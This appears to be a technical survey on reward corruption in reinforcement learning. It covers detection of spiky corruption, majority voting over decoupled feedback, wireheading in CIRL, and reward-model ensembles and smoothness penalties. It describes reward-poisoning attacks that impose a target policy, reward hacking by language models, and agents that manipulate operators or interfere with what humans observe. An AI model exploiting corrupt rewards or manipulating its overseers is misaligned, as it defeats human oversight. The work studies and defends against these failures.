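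For linear MDPs, an exact test shows whether an attacker can impose a target policy with little corruption. It checks whether fake rewards, limited in size and linear in the same features as the true ones, can make the target action better than every alternative in each state the target policy visits, without changing the target actions' own rewards. A convex quadratic program finds the largest margin by which the target action can beat the alternatives. If the margin is positive, the attack can succeed with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, any successful attack needs total corruption that grows in proportion to T, even against an ordinary algorithm with no defences.

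When the margin is positive, the attack needs few false readings because the attacker alters a reading only when the agent departs from the target policy. An agent whose regret per round shrinks to zero departs from that policy less and less often. The attack that kept the robot out of the kitchen works this way, since the adversary never had to alter a reading in the living room.

The attack can be impossible when options share features. Suppose there are three routes, and the reward for the third is always the average of the rewards for the other two. An agent that knows this will never estimate the third route to be better than both of the others, whatever fake rewards the attacker chooses within that structure, so the margin is at most zero. An agent with a separate table entry for each route wouldn't have this protection.

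To test the result outside linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues learned approximate linear features for more complex environments. The environments that their test classed as robust were much harder to poison. They caution that the theorem gives no guarantee for the original environments, which are often not linear. A finding of robustness also applies only to the chosen target policy, and a different harmful policy may still take little poisoning to induce.

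### Why a permanently corrupt state exceeds the budget

If the shower sensor is broken, a robot that stays in the shower for a million rounds receives a million false readings, so C is about 1,000,000. √T + C is then about 1,001,000, which is more than the largest possible regret. The robot loses 800,000. Under the stricter count of Wei and colleagues, C grows by at least 1 per round even if the robot never enters the shower. Trimming doesn't help either, because the readings are all 1 and removing some of them leaves the average unchanged.

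*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) makes the same criticism of budget models. Under the best known bounds, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even if only one state is adversarial in every episode. The paper proposes a model in which transitions can be adversarial only at fixed steps of each episode. If there are few such steps, a learner can keep regret growing only as the square root of the number of episodes, however extreme the deviations.

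However, this doesn't solve the shower problem. In their model, the losses (the negative of rewards) may change arbitrarily between episodes, but performance is still measured by the losses the agent observes. The same is true of most research on "adversarial" rewards. By that standard, a robot that stays in the shower and collects readings of 1 has zero regret.

The budget C and the number of corrupt states q therefore measure different things. A power fault that makes all five sensors read 1 for 1,000 rounds affects every state, so a model with a small q cannot describe it. But the fault adds at most 1,000 to C, an average of 0.001 per round over a million rounds. The choice between the models depends on which of the two the designers can limit.

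| Situation | What stays limited | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters click on an advertisement until the platform blocks them | The total number of false readings | Budget C |
| An intruder alters scores for one afternoon | The total number of false readings | Budget C |
| A sensor glitches at moments unrelated to the agent's behaviour | The share of false readings in every state | Probability ε |
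| One rater in fifty is malicious, and the system assigns raters at random | The share of false readings in every state | Probability ε |
| A shower sensor always reads 1 | The number of affected states | At most q corrupt states |
| A game awards points for circling in a lagoon | The part of the game where the score misleads | At most q corrupt states |

A low error rate in early data is not enough to justify either C or ε. In the grid experiment of Everitt and colleagues, only 4 percent of the readings would have been false for an agent that visited every tile equally often, but almost all of the readings Q-learning received were false.

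## Corrupt states that stand out from their neighbours

Readings from other rooms can reveal that the shower's sensor is broken, if the designers know how the rooms' true rewards are related. More readings from the shower alone cannot reveal this. Mancuso, Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh develop this idea in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). They assume that true reward changes smoothly between similar states, while corruption produces spikes, which are readings that differ sharply from those nearby. In a CRMDP that fits this assumption, the readings and a measure of similarity between states are enough to find every corrupt state.

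### Distances and violations

The measure of similarity is a distance function d(s, s′), expressed in the same units as reward. On a grid it might be the number of steps between two cells. True reward is smooth if, for every pair of states,

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

Cells one step apart can then differ in true reward by at most 1, and cells ten steps apart by at most 10. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

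The observed rewards may break the condition. The *Lipschitz violation* of a pair of states is the amount by which their readings differ beyond what the distance allows:

V(s, s′) = max(0, |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| − d(s, s′)).

The *total Lipschitz violation* of a state is the sum of its violations with all the states in some set, which starts as the whole state space. The paper's formula has "min" where this report has "max". That must be a misprint, because with "min" the total could never be positive and the algorithm would find nothing.

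### Running the algorithm by hand

The algorithm ranks the states by total violation and works down the list from the largest. It checks whether the next state still violates the condition with any remaining state. If so, it marks the state as corrupt and removes it. Otherwise it stops and treats the remaining states as uncorrupted.

In one of the paper's grids, a suspicious cell shows a reward of 11, while two cells one step away from it show rewards of 6 and 7. Those two cells are two steps from each other.

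| Cell | Violation with 11 | Violation with 6 | Violation with 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 11 | – | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 7 |
| Reads 6 | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Reads 7 | 3 | 0 | – | 3 |

The cell reading 11 comes first and violates the condition, so the algorithm removes it. The cell reading 6 comes next. Its only remaining neighbour reads 7 and is at a distance of 2, so the difference of 1 satisfies the condition and the algorithm stops, having identified one corrupt cell. With "min" in the formula, the totals would be 0, −1 and −1. The cell reading 11 would still come first, but its total would be 0, and the algorithm would stop without removing it.

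Without the third cell, the agent would have seen only the cells reading 11 and 6. It would find a total of 4 for both and could not tell which reading was wrong.

The algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states under three conditions:

1. The true reward is smooth.
2. Every corrupt state violates the smoothness condition with at least one uncorrupted state.
3. Every corrupt state has a larger total violation than every uncorrupted one.

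By the third condition, all the corrupt states come before all the others in the ranking. The algorithm stops right after the last corrupt state, because each corrupt state clashes with an uncorrupted state further down the list and uncorrupted states never clash with each other. Smoothness alone would not avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, since turning the true reward function upside down leaves it just as smooth.

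### Replacing the reward of a corrupt state

Smoothness also limits what a corrupt state can really be worth. Its true reward must be within d(s, s′) of the reward of every trusted state s′, so it is at least

max over trusted s′ of R̂(s′) − d(s, s′).

The cell reading 11 has neighbours worth 6 and 7. It is therefore worth at least 6, the larger of 6 - 1 and 7 - 1, and at most 7, the smaller of 6 + 1 and 7 + 1. Mancuso and colleagues replace the false reading with the lower bound, then train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the corrected rewards.

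The lower bound is the cautious choice, because no policy can then earn less than its corrected rewards promise. Let G be the true return of a policy and L its return under the corrected rewards. Let π* be the best policy by true reward and π_L the best by corrected reward. If π* never enters a corrupt state, its two returns are equal, and

G(π_L) ≥ L(π_L) ≥ L(π*) = G(π*).

The agent therefore learns an optimal policy. It also does so if π* passes through corrupt states whose lower bounds equal their true rewards. Otherwise, the loss is at most the sum of the gaps between true reward and lower bound along π*'s route. For the cell reading 11, that gap is at most 1 per visit.

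### Results in two gridworlds

Mancuso and colleagues tried the method with PPO on two small grids. Plain PPO, trained on the raw readings, had an observed return of 73 but a true return of only 48. With corrected rewards, the agent reached the optimum of 64. Compared with an agent trained directly on the true reward, it needed 1.81 times as many episodes on one grid and 2.08 times as many on the other.

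The agent will probably take some time to identify corrupt states reliably, because it can compare a reward reading only with readings from states it has already visited. Early in training, it may trust a false reading or reject a correct one.

The paper's diagram of the OnTheWay grid gives two of the inner corrupt cells a true reward of 6. This is inconsistent with the reported optimum of 64, but a value of 8 would fit. If 8 is right, the best route crosses those cells, and the agent found it even though it was using lower bounds there. That would make OnTheWay a harder test than a grid where the agent only has to avoid the corrupt cells.

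Both grids suit the method, however, because their true rewards vary gradually and the number of steps between states is a natural measure of distance. The experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

### Where the distance comes from

The designers have to supply the distance, and the algorithm's result depends heavily on it. Suppose the rooms in the five-room house stand in a row, in the order hall, bedroom, living room, kitchen, shower, and the designers set the distance between adjacent rooms to 0.2. The readings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so those of adjacent rooms differ by exactly the distance between them. The algorithm therefore removes nothing, and the robot stays in the shower.

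With other distances, the algorithm can detect the error. If the shower is 0.2 from the hall, 0.4 from the bedroom, 0.6 from the living room and 0.8 from the kitchen, its reading of 1 clashes with the hall by 0.6 and with the bedroom by 0.2. Its total of 0.8 is the largest in the house, so the algorithm removes it, and its lower bound equals its true reward of 0. But these distances are the differences in true reward between the shower and the other rooms, which the designers were hoping to learn. A useful distance has to come from knowledge that is easier to get, such as that two rooms serve the same purpose.

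The scale of the distance also matters, because false readings are accepted if distances are too large and real ones are rejected if they are too small. The grid in the Q-learning experiment of Everitt and colleagues is a useful example because its true reward changes abruptly, from 0.1 on the surrounding tiles to 0.9 on the goal tile. The corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1. Suppose the goal tile and the corrupt tile are not at the edge or near each other, and each step counts as a distance c.

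| Distance per step | Tiles removed | Where the agent settles | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Corrupt tile and goal | An empty tile | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | Corrupt tile | The goal | 0.9 |
| 1 | None | The corrupt tile | 0 |

At c = 0.5, the corrupt tile has a total violation of 4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.6 and the goal has 4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.2. Both look like spikes, so the algorithm removes both and gives the goal a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which leads the agent to avoid it. The method works only when c is at least 0.8 and below 0.9, and a designer who already knew that real rewards jump by 0.8 and false ones by 0.9 would have little need for an algorithm to distinguish them.

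In many tasks, the true reward can change sharply between neighbouring states. One chess move can turn a win into a loss, and one wrong character can break an otherwise correct program. If the distance between such states is set large enough to allow these jumps, it will often allow false reward readings as well.

### Errors that blend in

Corruption can also go undetected if it rises gradually. Suppose every cell in a long corridor is worth 5, but beyond a certain point the readings increase by 1 with each step, to 6, 7, 8 and so on. No two readings differ by more than the distance between their cells, so every total violation is zero, and the agent walks to the far end of the corridor.

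Smoothness still limits the error in a corrupt reading. If a state passes the check against a correctly read state at distance k, both its reading and its true reward are within k of that state's reward, so the reading can be wrong by at most 2k. This guarantee is strong when a correctly read state is one step away, but weak when the nearest is ten steps away, because a reading could then be 20 too high.

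An attacker can exploit gradual changes. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) showed that smoothly crafted false rewards can mislead a learner in a grid where only the goal gives reward. They were surprised to find that interfering in every episode took the attacker the least effort. Agents that explored less learned policies that were more robust to the false rewards. The study concerns ordinary learners, not the detection algorithm, but checking only for spikes offers no obvious defence against such an attack.

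A block of false readings that agree with each other can be worse, because it can make the algorithm remove correct ones. For example, four cells in a row might all be worth 5 but have readings of 5, 11, 11 and 11. The correct cell clashes with the others by 5, 4 and 3, a total of 12, while the corrupt cells have totals of only 5, 4 and 3. The algorithm removes the correct cell first and finds that the other three agree perfectly. It then computes a lower bound of 10 for a cell that is worth 5. The third condition rules this case out, but the designers can't check it from the readings. The lagoon in the boat race may be such a case, since the misleading score covers a whole loop.

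### From grids to language models

No later work seems to have run the detection algorithm on anything larger than a small grid. When the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms last checked the gridworld code, in March 2024, it had not changed since May 2019, the month before the paper came out. The basic algorithm compares every pair of states, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million states. It also needs a meaningful distance between states, which is easy to define for cells on a grid but not for essays or computer programs.

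Researchers have nevertheless applied the same reasoning to reward models. For text, they can compare only rewordings, which avoids the need to define a full distance. Two inputs with the same meaning are at distance 0, so any difference between their scores is a violation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) uses this test on models that score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 given images and a written goal. It holds the robot's behaviour fixed, rewords the goal, and counts a contradiction when one wording gets a 1 or 2 and another a 4 or 5. The test doesn't need correct labels, but without them it doesn't show which score is wrong.

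Such jumps are common in text reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered a standard set of test questions in 28 ways that should not change which of two answers is better. Swapping the format of the final answers to mathematics problems could reduce a model's accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent. They then trained a reward model to be smoother by penalising it for scoring an input and its paraphrase differently. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better answer.

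| Type of question | Standard model, original | Standard model, altered | Smoothed model, original | Smoothed model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The smoothed model loses less accuracy when the inputs change, even in ways it never trained on. But it is less accurate on the original questions in all four groups, and on the altered safety questions too, so more consistent scores are not necessarily more correct. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues still found the model useful in practice. Outputs selected with it, or produced by models trained with it, won up to 59 percent of comparisons against those obtained with the standard model.

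Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply smoothness to the model being trained instead of to the reward model. Their argument starts from pairs of similar outputs. If the true rewards of such a pair can differ by at most M, but the observed rewards differ by more than some larger number K, at least one reading must be wrong. They prove that when such pairs make up a share P of the policy's output pairs, the error in the reward model's predicted preferences (measured by its excess training loss) is at least

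2(σ(K) − σ(M))² P, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

With M = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 0.1, the minimum error is about 0.013. A policy that produces fewer such pairs therefore lowers this minimum.

The method penalises the squared length of the training gradient instead of searching for the pairs. This length measures how sharply the average observed reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly, so training favours policies whose reward is less sensitive to such changes. The method estimates the penalty's effect with little computation by calculating the gradient again at slightly shifted parameters and comparing the two.

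In one experiment, a small language model was trained on school mathematics, with its answers judged by a larger model that had access to the correct ones. Without the penalty, the gradient grew just as the small model began to exploit the judge, and true reward collapsed, whereas it kept improving when the penalty was used. Ackermann and colleagues also report that this penalty worked better than the usual one for moving away from the original model, both in tasks with reward models and in mathematics tasks with rule-based checks.

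The theory behind this is weaker than the proof for grids. It assumes continuous actions with fixed Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of distance between outputs under which the true reward varies smoothly. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representations, which might capture similarity of meaning, but they acknowledge that such a distance is hard to define. They also don't show that the method avoids regions where the observed reward is flat but wrong. For example, if a judge gives full marks to a wrong answer and to every rewording of it, there is no spike in reward for the method to detect.

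## Several sources of reward: when cross-checking recovers the truth

The smoothness assumption lets an agent check the shower's reading against readings from other rooms, but only if the designers know how the rooms' true rewards relate. Designers can provide a more direct check by giving the agent information about the shower while it is somewhere else. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask its owner whether it should spend its time in the shower. If the fault affects only what the robot perceives while in the shower, the answer it gets in the kitchen will be right.

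Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such check, because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*.

### Decoupled feedback and observation graphs

*Decoupled feedback* is feedback about a state or action other than the agent's current state or latest action. Everitt and colleagues model it by replacing the single observed reward function with one for each state the agent can be in. When the agent is in state s, it receives a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading of the reward in s′, R̂_s(s′). The reading is blank, written #, if the agent can learn nothing about s′ while in s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading is blank unless s′ = s.

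An *observation graph* shows which readings are available in each state. It has a dot for each state and an arrow from s to s′ if the agent can get a reading for s′ while in s, which makes s an *observer* of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the graph for the five-room house has five arrows, each from a room back to itself. If the robot can get readings for all five rooms from any room, the graph has 25 arrows and each room has five observers.

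A state now counts as corrupt if any reading the agent gets there is wrong, whichever state the reading is about. Assumption 12′, the new version of Assumption 12, requires every reading to be correct or blank in all safe states and in all but at most q risky states. The shower's fault may therefore falsify everything the robot learns in the shower, about any room, but it cannot affect what the robot learns in the kitchen about the shower.

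Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for sensory errors, which depend on where the agent is rather than on what the information is about. Some assumption like it is still necessary because their no-free-lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback.

### Two observers that agree

The paper's smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. In either state, the agent gets a reading of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards. The last column is for an ordinary agent, which gets a reading only for the state it is in, so it gets 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

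| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | Both | State 2 |
| 1 and 1 | Both | State 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the top one, so it knows both true rewards. The ordinary agent can rule out only the bottom row.

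This works because the two states give the same reading for state 1. If one gave 0 and the other gave 1, the agent would know that one of them was corrupt but not which. To settle every possible disagreement, it would need a reading from a third state.

### The general condition

Theorem 19 gives the condition for any number of states. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. Some policy then learns the true reward of every state in finite expected time if each state has either

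- at least one safe observer, or
- more than 2q observers.

Safe observers give correct readings by assumption. If a state has more than 2q observers and at most q of them are corrupt, at least q + 1 give a correct reading. All correct readings of the same state are equal, so the true reward gets at least q + 1 votes. A false value gets at most q votes, even if every corrupt observer gives the same one, so it loses a majority vote. The agent only has to collect a reading from each observer of each state.

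With exactly 2q observers, the vote can tie. If half the readings are 0 and half are 1, either half could be corrupt.

In the five-room house, q = 2 requires more than four observers, so the robot must be able to learn about each room from all five. Suppose the hall and the shower are both corrupt and give a reading of 1 for the shower, while the bedroom, living room and kitchen correctly give 0. The vote is three to two for 0. If the robot could learn nothing about the shower from the kitchen, the vote would be tied at two to two. With q = 3, even five observers would be too few, but a single safe observer would still be enough.

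If every state observes every other, the condition requires only that fewer than half the states are corrupt. Both Bayesian agents failed in the six-state example, which had only two corrupt states. With six observers for each state, a vote would have revealed the true rewards.

An agent can sometimes need fewer observers if it keeps track of which ones have been wrong. In the house, the vote on the shower shows that the hall and the shower are corrupt. Since q = 2, the other three rooms must be reliable, and one reading in any of them is enough to determine the reward of any other room. Everitt and colleagues mention that a similar theorem holds under slightly weaker conditions for an agent that excludes corrupt states this way.

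The vote counts each observer once, however many readings the agent gets from it. A robot that has spent a million steps in the shower and ten in the kitchen has one vote from each. A reward model trained on all the data together lacks this protection, because it may give more weight to situations that supply more data. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter suspect that long sequences of corrupt data could eventually mislead most practical reward predictors, and that an agent might supply such data on purpose. Feedback that the agent can influence requires other methods, such as the decoupled approval that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues propose in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

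### How long the learning takes

Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected learning time is at most

4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and D is the *diameter*, the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, by the best route.

The proof considers an agent that acts at random. For any state, some policy reaches it in at most D steps on average and therefore arrives within 2D steps at least half the time. The random agent matches that policy's actions for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D), so it reaches the state in at most 4D|A|^(2D) steps on average. There, the reading is about any particular state with probability 1/|S|, which multiplies the time by |S|. Adding up the times for all |S|² pairs of states gives the bound.

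For a five-by-five grid of tiles, |S| is 25. There are five actions (four moves and staying put), and opposite corners are eight steps apart, so D = 8. The bound is 32 × 5¹⁶ × 25³, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. At a million steps per second, that many steps would take more than 2,000 years.

The true figure is far lower. A random agent takes about 130 steps on average to cross this grid from one corner to the opposite one, while the bound in the proof is 5 × 10¹² steps for the same trip. An agent that knows the layout could stand on each tile in turn until it has received readings there for all 25 tiles, which takes about 95 steps per tile, or 2,400 steps for the whole grid. The bound establishes that a finite amount of experience is enough, but it is useless for estimating that amount.

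In larger environments, even an efficient explorer would take too long to collect a reading for every pair. A million states, for example, have 10¹² pairs. But the vote needs only 2q + 1 observers for each state, so with q = 10, about 21 million readings would be enough if the agent could choose what to ask about.

### Low regret in the long run

Theorem 20 shows that, under the conditions of Theorem 19, regret per step shrinks to zero for the CR agent, the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. When states were self-observing, the agent's long-run regret could be as high as 1 − 1/n per step.

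To prove this, Everitt and colleagues first construct a simpler policy with two stages. It explores until it knows the true rewards, then uses UCRL2, an existing algorithm for ordinary MDPs. Over t steps, its regret is at most

N + cD|S|√(t|A| log t) + √t.

Here N is the bound on exploration time and c is a constant of about 42. The last term accounts for UCRL2 failing, which happens with probability at most 1/√t and adds at most t to the regret. All three terms grow more slowly than t, so regret per step goes to zero.

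The CR agent must eventually do as well as the two-stage policy, because it minimizes expected regret under a prior that gives every environment in the class some probability. If its regret grew in proportion to t in even one environment, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the two-stage policy, which is impossible.

A bad prior can therefore delay learning but not prevent it, if the class satisfies the assumptions. The delay may be long. For the 25-tile grid, even without N, the bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 8 billion steps.

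### Which learning schemes meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues apply Theorem 19 to four ways of learning what people want.

| Learning scheme | Observers of a given state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The state itself | Only if the state is safe or q = 0 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | States from which a person could soon reach it | Often not |
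| Learning from stories | Any state in which the agent can hear a story about it | Yes, if there are more than 2q such states |
| Occasional careful human evaluation | Safe states, such as the lab | Yes |

In CIRL, when a person chooses one action over another, the states that follow the chosen action are probably worth at least as much as those that would have followed the other. The choice gives information about other states, but mostly ones within a few steps, so there may be too few sources of information about a given state to recover its true reward.

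A person who is deliberately teaching can provide more information about the reward. In a navigation experiment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an expert who acted as if alone taught the robot where the highest reward was but little else. A demonstration designed for teaching passed through both high-reward areas and gave the robot a better estimate of the reward.

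Stories are more flexible because they can be about any state that words can describe, and the agent might hear them almost anywhere. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had proposed that an agent could learn human values from novels, films, news and fairy tales, which describe events and how they turn out. A faulty channel in one room might supply only stories that praise the agent, but that room would be one corrupt observer among many.

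Careful human evaluation, a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, relies on having a source of reward information that is safe from corruption rather than on having many sources to compare. While in the lab, the robot can ask for an evaluation of any situation, including being in the shower.

Everitt and Hutter add that the schemes differ in when they allow a check. Human actions give the agent information about possible futures, so it can learn that a situation is bad before entering it. Comparisons between past events come afterwards, but a reward predictor can withhold a high reward until they confirm that the situation was as good as it looked. Stories can allow checks both before and after a situation.

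Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation solve the problem of sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, while ordinary reinforcement learning and CIRL probably don't. They expect agents that combine several kinds of evidence to be safest, and note that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements. These conclusions rest on informal reasoning about what each observation graph would look like. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to derive the graph for CIRL from a description of the problem.

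### Are inverse methods immune?

AI safety researchers had disagreed, mostly in informal discussions at conferences, about whether a CIRL agent could wirehead. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, and the robot treats what it sees only as evidence about that reward. Some argued that the robot is immune to wireheading because it has nothing to gain from corrupting its own evidence. Others replied that the robot sees only the actions that the reward leads the human to choose, so it is as vulnerable as an agent that sees a reward signal.

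The original game assumes that the robot always sees the current state and the human's action correctly. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample by dropping the assumption about the human's action. There are two states, and the robot can move to either one, stay where it is, or let the human decide. In state 1, the human's decision has no effect. In state 2, the human can choose action 1, which leads to state 1 with probability 1 − p, or action 2, which does so with probability 0.5 − p, where p is unknown.

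Whenever the robot lets the human decide in state 2, it sees the human take action 2 and then ends up in state 1 half the time. Two explanations fit these observations.

| | State 2 is corrupt | No state is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| State the human prefers | State 1 | State 2 |
| Human's real action in state 2 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| Action the robot sees | Action 2 | Action 2 |
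| Chance of moving to state 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the left-hand column, the human is trying to leave state 2 and the robot misreads the attempt. In the right-hand column, the human is trying to stay. The robot can't distinguish the two by watching longer, because both cases produce the same observations. If it considers corruption less likely than a working channel, it will conclude that the human prefers state 2, and it will stay there forever. If state 2 is corrupt, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

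Theorem 19 explains the failure. The human's choices in state 1 have no effect, so they reveal nothing, and the only information about which state is better comes from the corrupt state.

*CIRL Wireheading*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents an earlier form of the example. One reader objected that the robot can move from state 1 to state 2 but the human cannot, and asked what would happen if both had the same actions. The author replied that the move could just as well happen by chance. The example depends on the robot being able to stay in state 2 and on the human's behaviour in state 1 being uninformative. Another reader found the misperceived action artificial and would have preferred a human who acts against their own wishes. The author answered that neural networks do misread inputs, and that a human influenced by drugs or propaganda could be modelled similarly.

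The counterexample shows that CIRL agents are not immune to reward corruption, but it does not show that the robot has an incentive to corrupt its evidence. The robot pursues the human's true reward throughout but is mistaken about what it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the example is much harder to construct than a corrupt state for an ordinary agent, so CIRL agents may well be less vulnerable. They call CIRL a borderline case.

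Later work found other problems with CIRL and related models. *Human Control* (2023) describes an agent that can manipulate an operator before asking which of three options, numbered 0 to 2, the operator prefers. Manipulation shifts one kind of operator's answer up by one (and from 2 back to 0), while the other kind always answers accurately. An agent that considers the shifting kind more likely will manipulate the operator and then undo the expected shift. If the operator is actually the accurate kind, this correction makes every answer wrong. The error comes from the agent's incorrect model of how people respond, not from a desire to be misled.

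Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied a version of the assistance game in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. They proved that an optimal assistant sometimes has to interfere with what the human observes, even if the human acts optimally. If the human decides only by immediate outcomes, the assistant may interfere to learn the human's preferences, but this reason disappears if the human has a channel for communicating them. These results weaken the argument that an assistant that shares the human's goal has no motive to interfere, although such interference need not harm the human.

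### An error that all observers share

A majority vote is reliable only if q is at least the number of corrupt states. *CIRL Wireheading* warns that requiring several sources of evidence may not help if the corrupt state is replaced by a cluster of corrupt states that are consistent with each other. If the designers set q = 1 but there are three such states, and their rewards can be observed only from those three, then all three observations of each reward agree on the same false value and the vote accepts it.

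A single mistake can have the same effect if it occurs before the information reaches any observer. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the robot does useful work in the shower, and says so whenever it asks. The robot then gets a reading of 1 for the shower in all five rooms, so the vote is unanimous. A safe room doesn't help, because even a perfect channel transmits the owner's mistake. In terms of the theorem, all five rooms are corrupt, so Assumption 12′ is false for q = 2.

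If each of five observers is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a majority of them is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five instead pass on the judgement of one evaluator who is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding a thousand more observers who pass on the same judgement would not reduce that rate.

Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits sensory errors, and that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. But this limitation affects the schemes they favour as well as CIRL. If a robot hears the same fairy tale in a hundred rooms, any mistake by the story's author is repeated in all of them. Careful evaluation in the lab depends entirely on the evaluator. Demonstrations can share errors too, because a mediocre expert may make the same mistake in every room.

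One response is to limit how many evaluators may be wrong about any given state, instead of how many states may be corrupt. If at most one may be wrong, a majority vote among three evaluators gives the correct reward. The designers then have to show that two evaluators won't make the same error. The same problem arises with audits and groups of reward models, the usual second sources in practice.

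Adding a different *kind* of source does not always help either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines which reward functions remain possible after an agent has seen unlimited data of a given type. Combining two sources narrows the possibilities more than either does alone if each can rule out reward functions that the other cannot. Within a single environment, however, most types of data appear to leave similar ambiguities, so the paper suggests collecting data in several environments instead.

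If an agent has only two sources of reward information and one may be wrong, a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider what the agent should believe in this case. The standard Bayesian method multiplies the probabilities that the two sources give to each possible reward function. If the sources conflict because one of them rests on a false model, every reward function gets a very low probability from at least one source, and the result is likely to be meaningless.

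They prefer the agent to become less certain. In their example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The flights cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars and last 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Her words, taken literally, imply the 9-dollar flight, and her past choices imply the 1-dollar flight. Her true preference may lie in between. If she values an hour at 1 dollar, the 2-dollar flight is best, and if she values it at 1.50 dollars, the 6-dollar flight is best. The assistant should therefore keep all four possibilities open and ask her before booking. Their algorithm, which they tested in a toy environment, infers which rewards would fit behaviour between the two that the sources imply.

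Agreement between the sources is harder to handle. If both imply that a household robot should use soap when washing dishes, the robot should presumably use soap, since a robot that questioned every shared conclusion would never get anything done. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this, but note that it causes trouble when both sources agree on something undesirable. An agent that relies more on agreement is less able to recover when both sources are wrong in the same way.

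## Second sources in practice: audits, hidden tests and groups of reward models

Language-model training usually starts with one source of reward, a verifier or a reward model. Designers can add a second source by using another model, tests the agent has never seen, or people who check some of the outputs. The second source is less useful if it is wrong on the same outputs as the first.

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 10 percent of outputs, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, exactly two judges err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 and all three with probability 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they always err on the same outputs, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. Now suppose the judges share a single verdict on a random half of the outputs and judge the rest independently.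 The majority is then wrong 6.4 percent of the time. Using five such judges reduces this to 5.4 percent, but adding more can't bring it below 5 percent.

As with a single verifier, these rates can rise once training favours whatever the majority accepts.

### Groups of reward models

The most common way to get several judges is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such groups reduce exploitation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used groups both as the reward during training and to choose among finished outputs. Groups did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, not just different fine-tuning runs. But some kinds of exploitation survived because all the members made similar errors.

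When a group of reward models needs less compute, its members tend to have more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including a single network with several output layers. It cites a comparison in which groups built from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the network, were harder to exploit than groups of output layers. That makes sense if every mistake in the shared network affects all the output layers.

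Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a group cannot find its own shared errors. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's score is the true quality of the output, plus an error that all the judges share, plus an error of the judge's own. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J.

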